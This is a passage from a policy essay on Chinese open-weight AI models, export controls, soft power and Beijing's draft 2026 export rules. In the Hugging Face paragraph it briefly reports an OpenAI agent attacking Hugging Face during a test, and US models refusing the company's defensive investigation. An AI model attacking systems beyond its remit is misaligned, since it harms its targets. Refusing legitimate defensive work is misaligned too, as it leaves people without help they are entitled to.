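The robot makers AgiBot and Fourier have released training datasets, and the government is building platforms for sharing public data. But Luong also quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who described China's high-quality data in 2025 as "fragmented and scattered". Even adoption is less advanced than the theory implies. Luong cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States. The study covered China less well and did not measure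 use by factories, so it is only weak evidence against Luong's argument.

Luong thinks US chip controls will not stop the physical loop, because a small inspection model runs on modest hardware. The loop would give China a reason to favour open models even if it could buy every chip it wanted.

### Ding on diffusion

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) helps explain why a government might care so much about adoption. Ding argues that a country gains a lasting economic lead from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, mainly by spreading it through the whole economy, and less by inventing it first or dominating the most glamorous new industry. Japan did extremely well in electronics in the 1980s, for example, but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely through other industries.

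Free weights should help a technology spread, because a company can try a model cheaply and adapt it. But Ding thinks diffusion depends heavily on training many ordinary engineers, and has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. A factory with nobody who can adapt Qwen gains little from being able to download it. Ding's theory is about why some countries overtake others, and doesn't cover why a company publishes its weights.

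Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, a September analysis for CSIS, that the US strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. That could be true whatever the Chinese labs' motives are.

### Did export controls make the labs open?

Shao and Graylin say that US policies "forced Chinese AI companies into the open-source, low-cost model", and that no grand strategy was involved. Cheung and Wang describe much the same pressures but call the result a calculated strategy by Beijing.

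Shao and Graylin treat low cost and openness as one thing. The idea that the controls made Chinese models cheaper to build and run has some support. *DeepSeek's release of an open-weight frontier AI model*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the controls appear to have forced DeepSeek to find optimizations, for example in how it managed memory. CSIS doubts that the controls deserve much credit, because every leading lab was trying to become more efficient and DeepSeek's parent company had been obsessed with efficiency before the controls existed. Efficiency also doesn't explain openness by itself, since a lab can build an efficient model and keep it closed.

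A chip shortage isn't necessary for openness. Meta published the weights of its Llama models while it was one of the world's biggest buyers of AI chips. CSIS explains that Meta expected open models to help its social media and advertising businesses. OpenAI also released two open-weight models in August 2025. Meta, meanwhile, was reportedly planning to keep its next flagship model closed for reasons unrelated to its chip supply, including how much Chinese labs had learned from Llama.

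The Chinese government also supported open source before the chip controls of October 2022. Luong traces this support to Red Flag Linux, a government-funded attempt in the early 2000s to replace Microsoft Windows. The national AI plan of 2017 promoted open-source platforms, and technology companies and state-affiliated bodies founded the OpenAtom Foundation in June 2020 to support open-source projects. The US was already restricting Huawei by 2020, so worries about US pressure may have influenced the later steps. Red Flag Linux came before those restrictions, though it too was meant to reduce dependence on American software.

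The strongest evidence against the causal claim is that Chinese labs behaved differently under the same controls. Z.ai, Moonshot and Baidu kept their main models closed even after the US tightened the controls in October 2023, and changed course only after R1's release. Liang said in July 2024 that the chip bans were DeepSeek's main problem, but he gave other reasons for its openness.

It is much more plausible that the export controls made openness more useful. With more chips, Moonshot might have kept K3 closed for longer. Webster points out that Alibaba has more infrastructure than the start-ups, and Alibaba was also more willing to keep its best models closed. But Alibaba also had more cloud services to sell, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chips.

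US controls on closed models have also helped Chinese labs promote open ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order to Anthropic, and advertised it as a model that anyone could download across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai must have started building the model before the order, but the order gave it a strong selling point.

The shortage may now get worse. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, including data centres in other countries, so Chinese labs will find it harder to rent chips abroad. The rule probably doesn't cover a foreign host that runs an open model for its own customers, although a revenue-sharing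 contract with the lab might complicate this. If the chip shortage matters as much as Cheung and Wang think, Moonshot is likely to offer outside hosts better terms or give them its next model sooner.

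## What Beijing gains and how far it directs the labs

A lab that publishes for its own reasons can still be useful to the Chinese government. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026), a paper from CSET and the think tank RAND, describes open models as a source of soft power. Daniels and Dohmen compare the US and Chinese governments' AI action plans, both of which call for open models. They think China hopes to gain influence by spreading its technology and infrastructure abroad. They want Washington to respond by supporting American open models, adjusting its export controls and encouraging companies to use more permissive licences.

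### From free models to influence

The argument starts with developers abroad, who build on a Chinese model because it is free and works well. Webster says these developers might then view China more favorably, and that Qwen users might buy more Chinese cloud services. The increase in cloud sales is more plausible, but most of the money would go to Alibaba, and Qwen users can also choose an American host.

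Cheung and Wang add that Beijing gains influence over technical standards. They cite Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor who argued in June that countries that adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the standards and governance norms that come with them. At the Shanghai conference in July, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed more than a decade ago, except that the new body mainly offers models, which anyone can already download.

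Zhang doesn't speak for the government, and it isn't obvious how this would work. A developer in Kenya who downloads Qwen can retrain it and is still subject to Kenyan law. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political censorship built in. This is the clearest example of a norm that does come with the weights, but it is unlikely to earn China much goodwill.

### What adoption figures can show

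Good evidence supports the first step, adoption. Hugging Face downloads have grown, and Cheung and Wang report quick uptake in Africa and Latin America. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen.

But governments have options other than Chinese models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has counted 139 government-backed AI projects in an index covering 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by one of the index's compilers, discusses projects that use Qwen, Meta's Llama or models from the French company Mistral, and others that train a model from scratch.

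The share of US start-ups that use Chinese models must be much lower than the 80% commentators often repeat. That figure seems to come from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who was talking in 2025 only about start-ups that had chosen open models. Many start-ups use closed models, so the figure doesn't apply to start-ups as a whole.

Even accurate adoption figures don't show whether anyone's opinion of China has changed. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast in July 2026 that the popularity of Chinese models is "just a supply and demand problem". Many companies want cheap AI they can control, and hardly any US models meet that demand. Schaefer's own firm wants a model that is cheap, controllable and good enough, and does not care whether it is Chinese.

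Schaefer also described how Hugging Face responded after an OpenAI agent attacked it during a test that month. The company first tried to investigate with commercial US models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a company defending itself from an attacker, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. This was excellent publicity for open weights, but it may have done little for China's reputation, since Hugging Face needed a model without those restrictions and would presumably have used a suitable American one.

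Price may also limit the goodwill. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, staff writer Irene Zhang points out that K3 costs more than earlier Chinese models, which matters to the developing countries China most wants to win over. Free weights don't help them much if they can't afford the chips to run the model.

Meinhardt and colleagues ask policymakers to look closely at how people actually use the models. Surveying developers before and after they adopt a model would also help assess soft power.

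### Sheehan on the political advantages

Beijing could still value openness for its influence abroad, even if that influence is hard to measure. According to The Strategist, Matt Sheehan argues that open source has too many political advantages for the Communist Party to drop it. The Strategist doesn't list these advantages, but Webster's essay suggests what some of them might be: open releases showed that China wasn't as far behind as people thought, they make China look generous while US companies keep even their older models closed, and they put pressure on those companies' prices.

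Sheehan's earlier work suggests this may not last. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), which he wrote with Scott Singer, describes a policy that has swung between growth and control since 2017. Officials tend to loosen controls when they worry about the economy or falling behind in technology, and to tighten them when they feel confident. If that pattern holds, K3's success makes openness more politically valuable but also makes officials more likely to restrict it.

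### Readings of Xi's speech

Xi Jinping's speech on 17 July could support either expectation. The Wall Street Journal and other newspapers took it as an endorsement of open models, perhaps partly because of how it was translated. The CNAS commentary in The Wire China quotes Xi as urging his audience to "encourage open-source", which sounds like a policy on AI models. Webster's fuller version is "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which begins with the broad slogan from 2017.

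Xi offered four "views" on AI development, with openness first and security and control second. Webster thinks Beijing wants both and hasn't yet decided how to balance them. Schaefer agrees that Xi "said both things", but gives more weight to the order, because Chinese leaders often list principles by priority. Schaefer concludes that China has no intention of retreating from open source, but also expects a sharp increase in regulation.

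The Strategist also points to the chair's statement from a high-level meeting at the same conference. It calls for an open-source ecosystem, but also for governments to respect companies' own choices about matters such as intellectual property. The second request would be odd if Beijing were ordering its labs to publish.

ChinaTalk's writers disagree about whom Xi was addressing. Lily Ottinger thinks he may have been reassuring Chinese researchers who fear a crackdown like the one on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Aqib Zakaria suspects he was warning labs that want to close their models. Zhang thinks much of the speech was aimed at the Global South, and regards the choice between open and closed models as a matter of corporate strategy. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, compares the speech to Xi's 2017 Davos speech, which presented China as open for business weeks before China used economic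 pressure against South Korea.

Zakaria's reading would fit Alibaba's return to open weights, though competition is the more likely reason for it. Xi's speech is weak evidence that Beijing directs the labs, because even if he meant it as an instruction, he left companies a lot of room to ignore it.

### Why Beijing has not intervened

Webster asks why officials have let the labs publish such capable models, and offers some hypotheses drawn from conversations with Chinese and foreign experts.

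Webster thinks Chinese officials are confident they can handle dissidents using open models, though outsiders often expect the Party to worry about this. Anyone trying to reach many people on Chinese platforms faces identity checks and surveillance, whether or not they used AI to write the message, and the hardware to run the best models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars.

Cyberattacks are a more serious concern. A joint US–UK government analysis rated the leading Chinese models well behind the best US ones at hacking, but found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Webster suggests that officials already consider China very vulnerable to US hackers, so a new model changes an existing problem. An attacker also needs expertise and computing power. A senior engineer at Z.ai made a similar point to Cheung and Wang, saying that few people can run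 such a model at a dangerous scale and that the United States, the one country that certainly can, has better models of its own.

This is only partly reassuring. Zakaria estimates that running K3 costs a couple of million dollars, which many organizations or a rich individual could afford. Zhang mentions scam operations in Myanmar that want Chinese citizens' personal data. They could cause the state a lot of trouble without threatening it.

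Officials might also worry that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Webster points out that they could require labs to remove dangerous information from the training data or to train the model to refuse certain requests. Refusals are a weak safeguard in an open model, however, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply.

Finally, Chinese labs are roughly six months behind the leading US ones, so officials can expect the Americans to run into new dangers first. This is probably the best of Webster's reasons, but it weakens as the gap closes. The Strategist cites estimates from July that a Chinese lab could be as little as four months away from a model like Anthropic's Mythos.

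Webster also doubts that Beijing's inaction needs a special explanation. People who ask why officials haven't banned open models assume there was good reason to expect a ban. Webster compares them to American scholars who spent decades asking why China hadn't become a democracy.

### The case for a calculated strategy

Cheung and Wang see more planning behind the openness. Besides the chip shortage, they emphasize security at home. A ministry, bank or army unit that has a model's weights can run the model offline on classified data. For this reason, Chinese scholars have described open weights as a kind of sovereign infrastructure.

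But a ministry could get the weights privately, as Huawei could. The argument better explains why officials are comfortable with open models than why they would insist on them.

Some of Cheung and Wang's other evidence suggests that the government helps the labs without directing them. They quote Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who describes an approach in which the government "sets the stage" and "the market operates". They also acknowledge that companies have their own reasons to publish. They cite Chinese press reports of a dispute at Alibaba in January, in which technical staff wanted to release all the weights and management cared more about API revenue, and they don't mention any officials being involved.

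Deliberate protection would still count as a state strategy. The best evidence for it would be a case where officials stopped a company from closing a model or paid it to keep one open, but Cheung and Wang don't give one. In April, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that the government was unlikely to spend the billions needed to subsidize open models, because it cares much more about hardware. Meinhardt and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that government support played a substantial part in the success of open models but wasn't the only cause.

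Cheung and Wang were more convincing when they predicted that Beijing would adopt "tiered governance", in which labs could freely release basic models, would need a security review to release frontier ones, and would keep the most sensitive inside China. Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University, had proposed such a scheme in May at a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of models that labs may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make a biological weapon. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to the public.

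### The July meetings

Officials had already begun to discuss limits with the companies. In early July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to talk about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to The Wire China, the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) recounts a 21 July Financial Times report of further consultations, which also covered exports of training data and weights.

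The reports don't name Moonshot or DeepSeek, two of the best-known publishers of open models. Moonshot went ahead with releasing K3's weights less than a week after the Financial Times story.

The meetings are evidence that the government was prepared to limit openness, but they also make it less likely that Beijing had been directing the labs all along. By the time officials were asking companies how controls might work, the companies had already published several generations of models. Schaefer rejects the view, common on social media, that Beijing controls every part of this, and describes regulators who respond each week to some problem they hadn't considered. One such problem was Meta's deal for Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese roots. Schaefer says the deal made officials realize they needed legal tools to stop technology from leaving.

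### The October draft

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) identifies the draft as Announcement No. 48 and counts another 12 technologies in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the previous version, explains that companies may not export anything on the prohibited list, while exports of technologies on the much longer restricted list are subject to review. Schaefer says Beijing used the catalogue to prevent an unapproved transfer of TikTok's technology.

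Accounts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state newspaper's report, and in AsiaOne suggest that the draft would treat AI models roughly as follows:

- Companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.
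- They would need a licence for other important large models. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that a model's ranking would matter.
- Open-source exports would get a simplified licence.
- Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, and the controls would not cover technology that is already public.

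This is close to the tiers that Cheung and Wang predicted. They also called openness a calculated strategy, but correctly forecasting its limits doesn't confirm that it is one.

In July, Schaefer wondered whether posting weights online would count as an export. Under the draft it probably would, at least for a new model that contains restricted technology. The draft offers a simplified licence for open-source exports, which would be unnecessary if publishing software never counted as exporting it. The exemption for public technology protects models that are already out, such as K3, but it probably doesn't let a lab avoid the licence by publishing first, since that would defeat the purpose of the control. The ministry could still narrow the final rule, for example to cover the transfer of training methods but not the release of weights.

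The exemption for APIs would make closed models easier to export than open ones. A lab could sell access to its best model abroad immediately but might have to wait for permission to publish the weights. Schaefer had predicted and worried about such a delay because the commerce ministry has been slow to approve exports of rare earths even when everyone involved wanted the sale. The ministry also has little expertise in AI safety, and officials who can't tell whether a model is safe may prefer not to approve it. Moonshot and Alibaba already wait a week or two before releasing weights. If a licence took six months, other labs might have released better models by the time the weights came out.

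The ministry says the revision is routine and that it wants to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the ministry's statement that the revision isn't directed at any country. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), the trade expert Wendy Cutler says the draft shows how fragile the trade truce between Beijing and Washington is. The same article quotes Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, who cautions that in most cases export control doesn't mean a ban.

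Western analysts mostly see the draft as a warning. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, treats the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long-standing support. Two weeks before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk (2026), of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, predicted in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* that the most powerful Chinese models would not remain free to download.

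Thorbecke's interpretation fits the terms of the draft best. Beijing would gain the power to refuse a particular release without giving up the benefits of the others. That power has limits, because foreign users would keep every model they had already downloaded and lose only later versions.

The draft was still a proposal on 2 November, according to China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026). One part took effect immediately, and exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since 16 October. Moonshot nevertheless released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.
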